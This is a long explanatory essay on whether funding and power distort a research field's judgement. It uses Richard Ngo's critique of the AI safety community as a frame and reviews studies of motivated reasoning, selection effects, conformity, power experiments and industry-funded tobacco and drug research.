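# Whether power and funding corrupt a field's judgement, and when a community loses its standing to act on altruistic grounds

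## What it means to say that power and money corrupt a field's judgement

A group that sets out to do good may gain money, status and influence, and those gains may change what its members believe and what they work on. Philosophers of science and historians of medicine have studied this problem mostly where companies pay for research on their own products. It also arises among people who have no product to sell and who think of themselves, often rightly, as altruists.

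In August 2026, Richard Ngo, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, argued in *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* that researchers who wanted to make AI safe had instead helped the leading companies to build it faster, and that the pull of money, prestige and power had warped their reasoning. He wrote that their community "has lost any moral right to try to gain power on altruistic grounds".

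### The AI safety community

The AI safety community consists of the researchers, funders, advocates and company staff who work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. Many of them share funders, and many are friends. Their central worry, as Rohin Shah describes it in *What's been happening in AI alignment?*, is that AI systems smarter than people could become the dominant force on the planet, and that people could then fare as badly as gorillas have under human dominance. Members disagree about how likely a disaster is. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance of AI-caused human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, which is still high.

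Within the community, alignment research is work meant to make AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend. Capabilities research makes the systems more able, whatever people use them for. In Ngo's summary, the community's plan was to advance alignment faster than capabilities.

Much of AI safety's early money and staff came from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest of who gives to the field, traces the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, to a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. On the bulletin's rough figures, Coefficient Giving supplied about 70% of what the listed funders gave to AI safety in 2025. The organisation explains in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on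 AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it wants to move fast because transformative AI may be only a few years off, and that a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it.

Some of the money comes from the AI industry itself. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI says its main supporters include Coefficient Giving and a fund backed by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies.

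Many members also work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the companies building the technology they fear. Ngo records several reasons they gave, including that good safety research needs the most capable models and that somebody else would build those models anyway. A commenter on Ngo's earlier post, *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment*, argued in Anthropic's favour that it has done more good alignment research than whichever company would otherwise have held its place, and that it will probably support efforts to pause. Any of these reasons could be correct, but each is also a reason to take a well-paid job at the centre of AI development, so anyone who finds one convincing should check it with extra care.

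### Four meanings of corruption

The word "corruption" suggests a bribe or a lie, and the lie is the simplest case. Suppose the head of a research institute knows that a safety technique failed its test but tells his donors it passed. He has damaged the donors' judgement but not his own. Ngo thinks some of this happened, but most of his argument is about people who believed what they said.

Psychologists call the sincere version motivated reasoning, in which a person reaches the conclusion they want by weighing evidence unevenly. For example, an engineer gets an offer from an AI company at three times her salary. She reads the company's safety plan once and finds it sound, but she reads a critic's essay three times, until she finds a flaw. She takes the job sincerely believing that it will do good. In *The case for motivated reasoning* (1990), Ziva Kunda argues that people who want a certain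 conclusion draw on the beliefs and mental strategies most likely to yield it, but only as far as they can build a justification that seems reasonable. This limit restricts a chemist who hopes that a compound is stable more than someone who asks whether taking a job will make the arrival of advanced AI safer ten years from now, because the chemist will soon see whether the compound decomposes. Ngo emphasizes that the future could go in so many ways that a person can nearly always find one in which the attractive option is also the right one.

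Selection is a change in what a field believes or studies that comes from who gets funding, jobs or a hearing. It can happen without anyone being biased or changing their mind. Suppose ten researchers favour method A and ten favour method B. A foundation that believes in A funds eight of the researchers who favour it, and each of the eight trains two students in A. The field now has 26 adherents of A and 10 of B, so support for A has risen from half to almost three quarters, although no one has switched from B to A.

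Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, found this pattern in the testing of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Around 1980 cardiologists disagreed about how to test them. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard counted deaths, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the irregular beats stopped, which took days or weeks. Drug companies funded the quick method, and cancelled Winkle's contracts when he began to suspect deadly side effects. Morganroth's views were the same before and after the companies paid him. With their money he published a great deal, ran conferences and sat on government advisory panels, and his measure became the default even among researchers who took nothing from industry. In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs sharply raised the risk of death. By one estimate they had killed tens of thousands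 of patients, perhaps hundreds of thousands.

A historical case leaves room for the suspicion that the money had worked on Morganroth without his noticing. Holman and Bruner therefore built a simulation in which it could not. Twenty artificial researchers choose between giving a drug and withholding it, where withholding is in fact better, and they update their beliefs on the evidence by the rules of probability. Their methods differ, so that some of them make the drug look better than it is. Industry gives extra experiments to those whose methods flatter the drug. From time to time a researcher leaves, and the newcomer copies the method of an existing researcher *k* with probability

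E<sub>k</sub> / ΣE<sub>n</sub>,

which is the number of experiments *k* runs divided by the number that all the potential teachers run. Funding thus buys influence twice, over this year's evidence and over the next generation's methods. Even modest funding made the community markedly less likely to settle on the truth. When every researcher used the same method, the funder had nothing to choose between and the effect vanished.

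The funder in the model wants profit, but the mechanism works with any funder that has a preference, including a charitable foundation. Grantmakers have to choose what to fund, but their choices become dangerous when they are wrong and the people who could have pointed that out have left for lack of money. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to studies of social media and AI, where the companies also control the data. Within AI safety the evidence is more anecdotal. One researcher, replying to Ngo, recalled that in early 2023 his group saw several ways to make language models more capable, published none of them, and then struggled to keep staff and find funding.

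Conformity within a close group works differently. For example, four reviewers meet to discuss a grant, and three of them privately doubt the project. The one who supports it speaks first and praises it. The second reviewer assumes she knows something he doesn't. The third sees two colleagues in favour and drops his objection, and the last does not want to be the only one opposing a friend's project. All four approve it, though it would have lost three to one if they had written down their scores before the meeting.

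People often go along with a unanimous group even when the right answer is plain to see. In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) tested 210 people in Bern, repeating Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s. Each participant judged the length of lines in a room with five others, who were working for the experimenters and gave the same wrong answer aloud. The participants answered wrongly 33% of the time. When the experimenters paid for correct answers, the rate fell only to 25%. On political questions, 38% of answers followed the group.

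A room of strangers has no shared evidence to lose. For a research community the greater cost of conformity may lie in the experiments that nobody runs. In the model of Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, scientists choose repeatedly between treatments A and B, of which B is slightly better, and learn from their own results and their neighbours'. A scientist's score for A is

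u(A) = k(a − b) + the success rate she expects from A,

where *a* and *b* are the numbers of neighbours who used A and B last time, and *k* is the weight she puts on matching them. The score for B has the same form with *a* and *b* exchanged. Take five neighbours who all use A, and a *k* of 0.02. A then gains 0.1 and B loses 0.1, so she will not try B until she expects it to succeed more often by over 20 percentage points. If its true advantage is five points, she will probably never try it, and neither she nor her neighbours will see the results that could have changed their minds. Conformity on the whole made the simulated communities less likely to reach the truth, and some settled on a false belief for good.

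Weatherall and O'Connor also give a reasonable argument for following the majority, which is that it pools people's information when each person starts with separate and mostly reliable information. Deference, which means adopting a belief or plan because others hold it without checking the reasons oneself, is often sensible for this reason. The four reviewers could safely rely on one another if each had studied the project alone. Friends who read the same essays and get money from the same funder have less independent information to pool than the same number of people working separately.

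These differences matter most when somebody proposes a remedy. Honesty would stop the institute head but change little or nothing in the other examples. The engineer already reports her beliefs truthfully, the twenty researchers have nothing to confess, and two of the reviewers have already talked themselves out of the doubts they would have to disclose. Holman and Bruner examined guidelines for taking industry money that recommended protection for whistle-blowers, freedom to publish and outside oversight. They concluded that even perfect compliance would not affect selection. In the heart-drug case, they write, "There was no whistle to be blown". An independent funder could even do harm. When they added one to their model that rewarded the most productive researchers, it gave more money to those whom industry had made productive, and the community did worse unless the new funder ignored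 industry-funded work.

A member of the field who insists that colleagues are sincere therefore answers only the accusation of lying. Pointing to a large grant, as a critic might, does not yet establish any of the four accusations.

### Distorted judgement, bad results and lost standing

Arguments about a field's corruption tend to treat three questions as one: whether something distorted its judgement, whether its work turned out badly, and whether it has lost its standing, meaning its moral claim to act, seek power or be trusted because it serves others. Answering one doesn't settle the others. A doctor may prescribe a drug because its maker pays him, and the patient may recover. A careful expedition leader may lose climbers to an avalanche no one could have forecast. A group with sound judgement and good results might still lose its standing by hiding what it was doing.

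Ngo keeps the questions apart more than a summary of his conclusion may suggest. He is not confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world, and he does not think alignment researchers are less ethical than other elites. He bases his case on what he calls pessimization, a tendency to produce the opposite of one's stated goals. He argues that people who show this tendency cannot be trusted with great power, and neither can communities that fail to hold them to account. He therefore judges a community's results against its own aims, and uses that judgement to assess its standing.

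That inference needs a further premise, because a group can miss its aims without reasoning badly. One commenter on Ngo's earlier post offered a simpler explanation, that capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment and that drawing attention to powerful AI was bound to make some people race to build it. If so, there may have been no mistake, since no available course would have gone much better. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power?* (2026) suggests that the community may simply have had too few people in the right places to win its fights inside the companies.

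A group's failure is weaker evidence of distorted judgement when the problem is hard. Suppose that a group with distorted judgement would fail 95% of the time and a clear-headed group 80% of the time. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that a group's judgement was distorted should raise that to about 54% after learning that the group failed. If a clear-headed group would have failed only 20% of the time, they should raise it to about 83%. Nobody knows whether 80% or 20% is closer to the truth for AI alignment. How the members reasoned would be better evidence, because the difficulty of alignment would explain a failure but not biased reasoning. One could check whether they kept finding new reasons for the course that also paid best, and whether they dropped old reasons when events refuted them.

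### What chosen cases can show

The comparisons that bear on Ngo's charge come from tobacco and drug research, research on Alzheimer's disease and malaria, the dealings of the NAACP (the American civil rights organisation) with a donor called the Garland Fund, and the twentieth-century population control movement. They are useful because in each case a few people or bodies held much of the money or authority, many of those involved believed they were serving the public, and later investigators could trace who paid and who decided. Investigators also studied these cases because something had gone wrong, or because critics said it had.

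Cases picked in this way cannot show how often power corrupts. Five damaged fields might be five out of six that grew rich or five out of six hundred, and few people write the history of a field that received a lot of money and kept its good judgement. The same gap weakens any list of warning signs. Even if every damaged field had one dominant funder, we would need to count the healthy fields that also had one before treating it as a warning sign.

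Some studies have a proper comparison group. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) cites evidence from many sciences that work with industry ties reaches the results industry prefers more often than work without them. That evidence concerns companies protecting a product, though, and it is uncertain how far it applies to donors and researchers with charitable aims.

Even in a well-documented case, it can be unclear why a field rejected good evidence. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis made the student doctors in his Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands, and the death rate fell sharply from about 10%. His peers rejected the practice anyway. Weatherall and O'Connor use the episode to introduce their model of conformity, but concede in a footnote that nobody can know that conformity was the reason.

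Cases can show a mechanism at work, step by step, so that readers can look for the same steps elsewhere. But they cannot support the broadest remark in Ngo's essay, that he knows of no community of similar size able to avoid the corrupting effects of this much power, because that is a claim about frequency. Testing it would require a list of communities that gained such power, compiled by someone who did not yet know how each had turned out.

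## Experiments on power, personal stakes and sincere belief

In these experiments, researchers randomly choose which participants receive power or a personal stake. If the two groups then judge differently, the reason cannot be that a certain kind of person seeks power, as it could be in a historical case. The experiments study individuals, however, so they can show motivated reasoning but not selection.

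In an early experiment of this kind in 1972, David Kipnis had 28 business students each manage a group of workers in a simulated company. Half of the managers could raise or cut pay, transfer workers and dismiss them. The other half had only their title and their powers of persuasion. The workers did not exist, and Kipnis gave every manager the same reports of their output. Almost all the managers with the extra powers used them. They also thought less of their workers than the other managers did, and were more inclined to attribute the workers' efforts to their own orders. With 14 managers in each group, chance could have exaggerated these differences, so larger experiments are a better guide.

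### Remembering power

Many later researchers replaced the simulated company with a writing exercise. In experiments published in 2006 by Adam Galinsky and colleagues, some participants described a time when they had power over someone, and others a time when someone had power over them. In one experiment, 42 students then read about a colleague who had a bad meal at a restaurant recommended by a friend. The colleague emailed the friend that the place was "marvelous, just marvelous". The students knew this was sarcasm, but the friend had no way to tell. They rated how the friend would take the message, with lower numbers meaning more sarcastic. Those who had written about having power expected the friend to see more sarcasm, with an average rating of 3.74 compared with 4.84 for the others, as if power had made them forget that the friend did not know what they knew.

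*Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016) repeated the experiment with 2,969 people, most of them students at 20 sites in the United States and Canada. The averages were 3.75 and 3.80, a gap of 0.03 standard deviations, compared with 0.77 in the original experiment. The margin of error ran only from −0.04 to 0.10.

In another of Galinsky's experiments, people drew a capital E on their foreheads. Someone who draws it so that it looks backwards to everyone else has ignored the viewer's perspective. *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1* (Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk, 2017) repeated the experiment in person and online. Results from the American online sample leaned the way Galinsky had predicted, but those from the other samples did not. The overall odds ratio was 0.85, where 1 means no difference, with a margin of error from 0.55 to 1.33. This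 is too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. The claim that remembering power makes people worse at seeing other points of view is therefore too uncertain to rely on.

The evidence that power makes people ignore advice has held up somewhat better. Researchers measure how far advice moves a person with the formula

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advisor's answer − first answer).

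Suppose a woman guesses that a jar holds $10 in coins, hears that someone else guessed $20, and settles on $12. She has moved $2 out of a possible $10, so she gave the other guess a weight of 0.2. When neither person has reason to think they know more, a good policy is to split the difference, a weight of 0.5, but most people move much less.

In *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (2011), See, Morrison and colleagues gave this task to 254 adults. Those who had written about having power put a weight of 0.19 on advice, compared with 0.28 for those who had written about lacking it and 0.26 for those who had written about their meals. The first group was also more confident in its guesses, but no more accurate. In another experiment, 126 students estimated tuition fees at seven universities. The high-power group put a weight of 0.19 on advice and the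 low-power group 0.25. This time the advice came from real students and was sometimes poor, so ignoring it would not necessarily have made the estimates worse. The high-power group's final estimates were off by $10,015 on average and the low-power group's by $8,748. See and colleagues conclude that power made people less accurate, but if power had no effect, a gap that large would still occur by chance about 9% of the time.

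They also surveyed 208 people who were about to start a business degree, most of them still in full-time jobs, and asked roughly four coworkers of each person how well that person took advice. People who reported more power at work took slightly less advice, but only after an adjustment for other factors, including whether their coworkers thought they were good leaders. Without the adjustment, the correlation was −0.09, small enough to be due to chance. People whose coworkers thought they were good leaders took more advice, and this association was much stronger than the one with power.

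Tost, Gino and Larrick reported far larger effects in *Power, competitiveness, and advice taking* (2012). In an experiment with 132 students, again with jars of coins, the high-power group put a weight of 0.14 on advice and the low-power group 0.63. When the advisor had practised the task, high-power participants ignored the advice completely on 75.5% of their judgements, against 9.4% in the low-power group. In another experiment, where the advisor had been among the top 5% of earlier performers, the high-power group ignored the advice on 56.0% of judgements and the low-power group on 6.7%. Tost and colleagues offer competitiveness as part of the explanation, since participants who felt powerful felt more competitive when the advisor was an expert.

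Writing a few sentences about an old memory seems unlikely to have such a large effect. The gap between the groups was 0.49 here but 0.09 in the larger experiment by See and colleagues, which used nearly the same task and a similar writing exercise. After Harvard investigated allegations that Francesca Gino had falsified data in other papers, which she denies, some of her co-authors set up Many Co-Authors, a project to establish who collected and held the data behind 138 papers she helped to write. That isn't evidence of a fault in this paper, but it is another reason for caution. Going by the smaller numbers, which are safer to rely on, a sense of power seems to make people somewhat surer of themselves and somewhat less willing to listen.

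In all of these writing experiments, it is hard to tell whether the exercise changed how powerful participants felt in the laboratory. See and colleagues checked by asking how powerful the remembered situation had made them feel, but a person could truthfully answer "very" while feeling no more powerful than usual.

### Power over other people's money

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) gave participants actual power in the games reported in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*. Leaders alone decided how much money they and their followers received. They could choose a payout that was good for the group, or one that raised their own earnings but shrank the group's total. In a study of 478 people, leaders took more at the group's expense when they had more followers, and when they had more payouts to choose from. Leaders with more choice may simply have had more opportunity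 to take money, without power having changed their judgement.

In a further study, Bendahan and colleagues followed the behaviour of 240 people over time. Leaders who scored high on honesty took less at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. Leaders with both a lot of power and high testosterone behaved worst. Statistical interactions like this often fail to replicate, so this result deserves less weight than the simpler finding about followers and choices.

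Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019) used a similar game in *Does power corrupt the mind?* to test whether power also affects how leaders think about right and wrong. Leaders in charge of three followers reasoned less from moral principle than leaders in charge of one, a difference that opportunity alone would not explain.

Power affects people differently. In *Does power corrupt or enable?*, DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012) surveyed working adults and ran a laboratory experiment to study the role of moral identity, meaning how central being a moral person is to someone's sense of who they are. Feeling powerful went with more selfish behaviour among people with a weak moral identity and less among people with a strong one. On this account, power frees people to act on what they already care about. In *Interpersonal Power*, a review, Sturm and Antonakis (2014) likewise note that power's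 consequences are not always predictably negative.

This is the best experimental evidence in favour of trusting altruists with power, and it applies to the many people in AI safety who took up the work to prevent a catastrophe. But it has two limits. The honest leaders in Bendahan's game also started well, so good early decisions are weak evidence about later ones. And selfishness is only one way to go wrong. A charity director who gains a large budget might become more devoted to her cause, but also surer of her plan and less interested in what her critics think. She would take nothing for herself, but if the plan were bad, she would carry it out more thoroughly than a lazier or greedier director.

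### Taking a side in a lawsuit

The experiments on personal stakes come closer to Ngo's charge, because they test for motivated reasoning. In 1995 Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer published an experiment based on a real case from Texas, in which an injured motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. They paired students and assigned one in each pair to be the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony, and each knew the other had the same pages.

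Before negotiating, each participant privately wrote down what settlement a neutral party would consider fair. Each also guessed what a Texas judge, who had read the same material, had awarded. A guess close to the true figure earned a bonus, and the opponent would not see it, so nobody could gain by exaggerating. The pair then had half an hour to agree on a settlement. Delay cost both money, and if they failed to agree, the judge's figure applied.

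The motorcyclists guessed that the judge had awarded roughly $18,500 more than the drivers guessed, and 28% of the pairs failed to settle. Only 6% failed among pairs who followed otherwise the same procedure but learned which side they were on after reading the case. Everyone in both groups had a side and wanted to win by the time they negotiated, but only the first group had a side while reading. A student who reads as the motorcyclist notices the driver's carelessness and passes over the motorcyclist's speed, so by the end the case really does look strong to them. A student who gets a side after reading has already noticed both the carelessness and the speed.

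Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment on computers. Pairs again settled less often when they knew their sides in advance, but the effect was much smaller. The direction of the effect therefore looks dependable, but the jump from 6% to 28% is probably larger than usual.

The same kind of bias can be expensive for the people who have it. In *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) had people negotiate a dispute in which failing to agree led to a strike that cost both sides money. Strikes lasted longer when the two sides' ideas of a fair outcome were further apart. Complicated background information made the bias worse, presumably because it gave each side more facts to choose from. The bias shrank after the two sides bargained.

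Babcock and Loewenstein also tested ways to reduce the bias. Explaining it to participants before they read the case made them better at predicting that their opponents would be biased, but did not change their own estimates. Asking them to write an essay making the opponent's case did not help either and, if anything, moved the two sides further apart. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1998) found that asking people to list the weaknesses of their own case did work. In that experiment, the gap between the two sides' guesses fell from about $21,800 to about $4,700, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%. The sample was small, and the 1995 experiment showed a smaller effect when it was repeated, which is a reason to expect less from this remedy too.

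Reading about bias may have failed as a cure because it only taught people to spot bias in others. Writing an essay for the other side may have failed because the writer can pick arguments that are easy to answer, or treat the exercise as a performance. The successful cure, listing the weaknesses in one's own case, makes a person look for the specific facts they skipped. For an employee of an AI company, the equivalent would be to write down what would have to be true for the company to be making things worse, and which of those things are already true.

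Participants in the lawsuit stood to gain personally, whereas auditors are supposed to be neutral. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested how impartial people in such a role remain towards a client. Participants valued a company, some on behalf of a party who wanted a high figure and others for one who wanted a low figure. They gave a public valuation and then a private one, for which they had a clear incentive to be objective. If the public figures had been favours to the client, the private ones should have moved back towards the middle, but they stayed biased. Moore and colleagues conclude that participants believed their own biased valuations.

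Affiliation alone can therefore bias a person's judgement, even when they have strong reasons to be accurate. A safety researcher at an AI company has a salary and often shares in addition to the affiliation. The researcher's questions also have no correct answer already on record, unlike the case decided by the Texas judge.

### From an hour in the laboratory to a career

Most of these people were students who spent less than an hour on an unfamiliar task they would never see again. Professionals have practice, colleagues who check their work and a reputation to lose, so one could reasonably expect them to do better.

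The limited evidence available gives that hope little support. *Forming beliefs about adjudicated outcomes* (1995) describes an experiment on legal disputes in which only the participants whose assigned roles matched their long experience were too optimistic about the outcome. Experience may teach people to argue for a side as much as to judge. In research by Loewenstein and others, reported by Carnegie Mellon University, working physicians and financial planners evaluated rules on conflicts of interest. Members of each profession judged rules more harshly when the rules would bind their own profession, and the pattern was stronger among the planners. The idea for the study came from doctors' objections to a hospital's new policy, which led the researchers to wonder whether the objections would sound as ridiculous if they were about another field.

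A small bias can also grow large over time. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, use the term "moral seduction" for the way conflicts of interest compromise professionals, who often do not notice how far they have gone. In an invented example, a researcher joins an AI company thinking it equally likely that the company makes the world safer or more dangerous. Every three months she meets one good argument on each side. Each should shift her odds by a factor of 2, so the two should cancel out. But she is slightly harder on the unwelcome argument, in a way that neither she nor a colleague would recognise as dishonest, and lets it shift the odds by a factor of only 1.8. Her odds that the company makes the world safer then rise by a factor of 2/1.8, or about 1.11, each quarter. After five years they have risen about eightfold,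 and she is 89% sure that it does.

The calculation assumes that nothing interrupts the drift, but in many jobs something does, as when the hopeful chemist's compound decomposes. The negotiators in Thompson and Loewenstein's study became less biased after dealing with the other side. How much a career multiplies the bias seen in the laboratory therefore depends on how often the work clearly shows whether people were right, and on how often they have to deal with opponents who can penalise their mistakes. Research on the risks of AI systems that do not exist yet rarely produces such clear results. Contact with opponents varies among its researchers, and one who spends every week among colleagues with the same employer and the same hopes gets much less correction than one who regularly has to persuade a sceptic.

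The laboratory experiments also leave out the fact that people choose their careers. Babcock and her colleagues assigned the sides at random, so the gap between motorcyclists and drivers had to come from having a side. If the staff of an AI company think better of it than outsiders do, some may have talked themselves into that view after they arrived, while others joined because they already held it. A survey taken today could not separate the two groups, but they could be separated using records of what people believed before they got the job offer and of what they said would change their minds.

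## Tobacco and drug research: how funding shifts findings without bribery

Many medical journals print who paid for a study, so researchers can sort studies by funder and count how often the results suited the funder. Industry-funded studies tend to favour the industry, even when their methods look as good as those of other studies. This pattern is known as the funding effect, and *Cannabis companies and the sponsorship of scientific research*, a Canadian case study, describes it as well established across industries and scientific fields.

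### Reviews of passive smoking

In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, Barnes and Bero (1998) collected 106 review articles from 1980 to 1995. Review articles usually contain no new data, only their writers' judgement of what existing studies add up to. Two assessors graded the quality of each article without knowing who had written it or what Barnes and Bero expected to find. Barnes and Bero counted writers as affiliated with the tobacco industry if they had received its money or taken part in activities it sponsored.

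Authors affiliated with the tobacco industry wrote 31 of the reviews and concluded in 29 of them (94%) that passive smoking was not harmful. Other authors reached that conclusion in 10 of 75 reviews (13%), so affiliated authors were about seven times as likely to find no harm. BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* (1998) gives the figure as 88 times because it compares odds instead of percentages. The odds of finding no harm were 29 to 2 for affiliated authors and 10 to 65 for the others, a ratio of 94, which falls to 88.4 after adjusting for quality, peer review, topic and year. The confidence interval runs from 16 to 477, mainly because so few affiliated authors disagreed with the industry, but even the low end is a very large effect. None of the other factors, including review quality, predicted the conclusion.

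Both groups could read the same studies, so the evidence does not explain the gap. Money may have changed how some reviewers read the evidence, or the industry may have looked for reviewers who already doubted the danger, and either would produce the same counts.

Some of the industry's research was simply dishonest, as millions of internal documents showed after lawsuits forced the companies to release them. Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* describes a German laboratory that the cigarette company Philip Morris bought in 1970. Its coordinator, a Swedish professor with secret ties to the industry, passed its findings to executives in the United States, who decided what to publish. The unpublished studies included evidence that the smoke drifting off a burning cigarette is more toxic than the smoke a smoker inhales. In another case, a tobacco industry law firm managed a Japanese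 study of smokers' spouses, and an industry consultant published it as sole author. One of the original Japanese investigators had kept the data and later showed that the full set led to a different conclusion.

The tobacco figures therefore reflect both deceit and any subtler effects of the money. Drug trials are better for studying the subtler effects because their methods are easier to check.

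### Why sponsored drug trials look sound

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a systematic review that Lundh and colleagues updated in 2017, combines 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies had favourable results on effectiveness 1.27 times as often (margin of error 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 out of 100 independent studies had such results, one would expect about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies to have them. Sponsored studies also had favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (margin of error 1.19 to 1.51). Only four papers had usable figures on harmful side effects, too few to show a difference in either direction.

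This effect is much smaller than the one in the tobacco reviews. A likely reason is that researchers running a trial have to report how many patients recovered, which limits what they can claim, while a reviewer can choose which studies to stress.

Yet the sponsored studies did not look worse on the standard checks for bias. Lundh and colleagues found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how well the two groups assigned patients at random, hid the upcoming assignments from staff, kept track of patients and reported the outcomes they had measured. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who got which treatment.

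These checks cover how researchers carried out a trial, but not whether its question was fair or whether the company ran another trial and never published it.

A sponsor can get a good result honestly by testing its drug against a weak comparator. Suppose a new painkiller helps 50% of patients, an older rival helps 55% and a placebo helps 30%. A flawless trial against the placebo would show the new drug ahead by 20 percentage points, while a flawless trial against the rival would show it behind by five. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview which found that most industry-funded trials compared the sponsor's drug with a placebo, another of the company's own drugs or a different dose of the same drug.

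Selective publication is harder to detect. If a company runs six sound trials and publishes only the three with the best results, a reader who inspects those three will find nothing wrong. A published report can also depart from the trial's original plan, which readers may never see.

Companies may also sponsor better products. If they pay for large trials only when a drug has done well in early tests, sponsored trials should have better results even if no one distorted anything. Comparing trials of the same drugs by different sponsors can test this explanation, because the quality of the drugs cannot then explain the difference. The economist Tamar Oostrom made such a comparison. According to an assessment quoted in Drug Discovery News, her study gives strong evidence of publication bias but could not capture the full extent of unpublished trials.

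The Cochrane figures give another reason to doubt that better products explain everything. Conclusions agreed with results less often in sponsored studies than in independent ones, by a ratio of 0.83. A good drug would improve both the results and the conclusions, so it would not explain a gap between them. Lundh and colleagues list such "spin" as one possible route for bias, according to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017). Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, calls its evidence of bias "definitive", which is stronger than the review's own grades of moderate for results and low for conclusions. The association looks dependable, but how much each cause contributes is much less certain.

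### How a field's average can move when nobody changes their mind

A funder can also choose whom to support among researchers who already disagree. In Holman and Bruner's simulation, industry pays for extra experiments by researchers whose methods make its drug look better, and newcomers tend to copy the methods of whoever runs the most experiments.

In the simulation, withholding the drug succeeds 50% of the time and giving it succeeds 45%. Holman and Bruner give each researcher a personal success rate for each option, drawn at random from around the true rate, to represent differences in method. Each researcher runs 50 to 100 experiments a round. In one version, industry adds 20 experiments a round for any researcher whose method gives the drug a success rate above 48%. Newcomers start with random beliefs about the drug, whatever method they copy.

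A simpler example, with invented numbers, isolates the effect of funding and recruitment. A field has 100 researchers. Half use a quick test, which suggests that a drug saves two extra lives per 100 patients. The other half use a slow test, which correctly shows that the drug causes four extra deaths per 100 patients. Each researcher runs ten experiments a round until a company funds those who use the quick test, who then run 30. After each round, 20 researchers retire, in proportion to the size of each group. The 20 newcomers who replace them are split between the tests in proportion to the number of experiments done with each, and they use the same test for the rest of their careers.

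In the first round, the quick test accounts for 1,500 of the 2,000 experiments, so 15 of the 20 newcomers learn it. Ten of its users retire, so the number of users grows from 50 to 55. The table continues the calculation, rounded to whole people.

| Round | Researchers using the quick test | Share of experiments using it | Average of all researchers' estimates (lives saved per 100 patients) | Average result across all experiments (lives saved per 100 patients) |
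|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before funding | 50 | 50% | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| 1 | 50 | 75% | −1.0 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 55 | 79% | −0.7 | +0.7 |
| 3 | 60 | 82% | −0.4 | +0.9 |
| 4 | 64 | 84% | −0.2 | +1.1 |
| 5 | 68 | 86% | +0.1 | +1.2 |

By the fifth round the average researcher thinks the drug saves lives, although no one has changed their mind or reported a false result. A doctor who averages the published experiments gets the wrong answer as soon as the money arrives. If the company then stopped paying, the field would not recover, because newcomers would learn the two tests in the existing proportions of 68 to 32.

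The extra experiments in Holman and Bruner's model also persuade existing researchers, but neither the model nor this example includes a decisive experiment that everyone accepts. Real fields sometimes get one, as cardiology did with the 1989 trial of the heart-rhythm drugs.

The model also doesn't justify making everyone use the same method. Differences in method made the simulated community less accurate even without industry money, but only because, in the model, a researcher with no personal bias measures the truth. A real field that agreed on one method might agree on a bad one. If every cardiologist had judged the drugs by counting irregular heartbeats, companies would not have needed to choose which cardiologists to fund, and the deaths would have taken longer to discover.

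The history of those drugs shows how a company can make one side of an honest dispute more prominent. Lown warned in 1979 that the drugs could sometimes worsen an irregular heartbeat and threaten the patient's life. Drug companies organised a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration should evaluate the drugs, and arranged for Morganroth to chair it. One speaker called it "unreasonably expensive" to measure whether the drugs prevented cardiac deaths, and attendees heard how irregular heartbeats could be measured instead. Another speaker argued that researchers should not use Lown's system for sorting patients by risk. Researchers with other views attended but did not get to present them.

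Many of the researchers with industry funding later played leading roles in the trial that exposed the danger, which they would have been unlikely to do if they had been knowingly protecting the companies. Many had also received grants from the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of medical research in the United States. This public money did not help the other side much, because it went to the same people.

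### Which questions researchers study

A funder can also influence a field by deciding what it studies, even if every result is correct. Alice Fabbri and colleagues reviewed 36 articles about companies' influence on research agendas (University of Sydney, 2018). In 19 of them, researchers had compared topics by sponsor and found that industry favoured work on products and activities it could sell. In ten others, scientists who were surveyed or interviewed were generally aware that sponsors could affect their choice of topic, but awareness alone evidently does not remove the influence.

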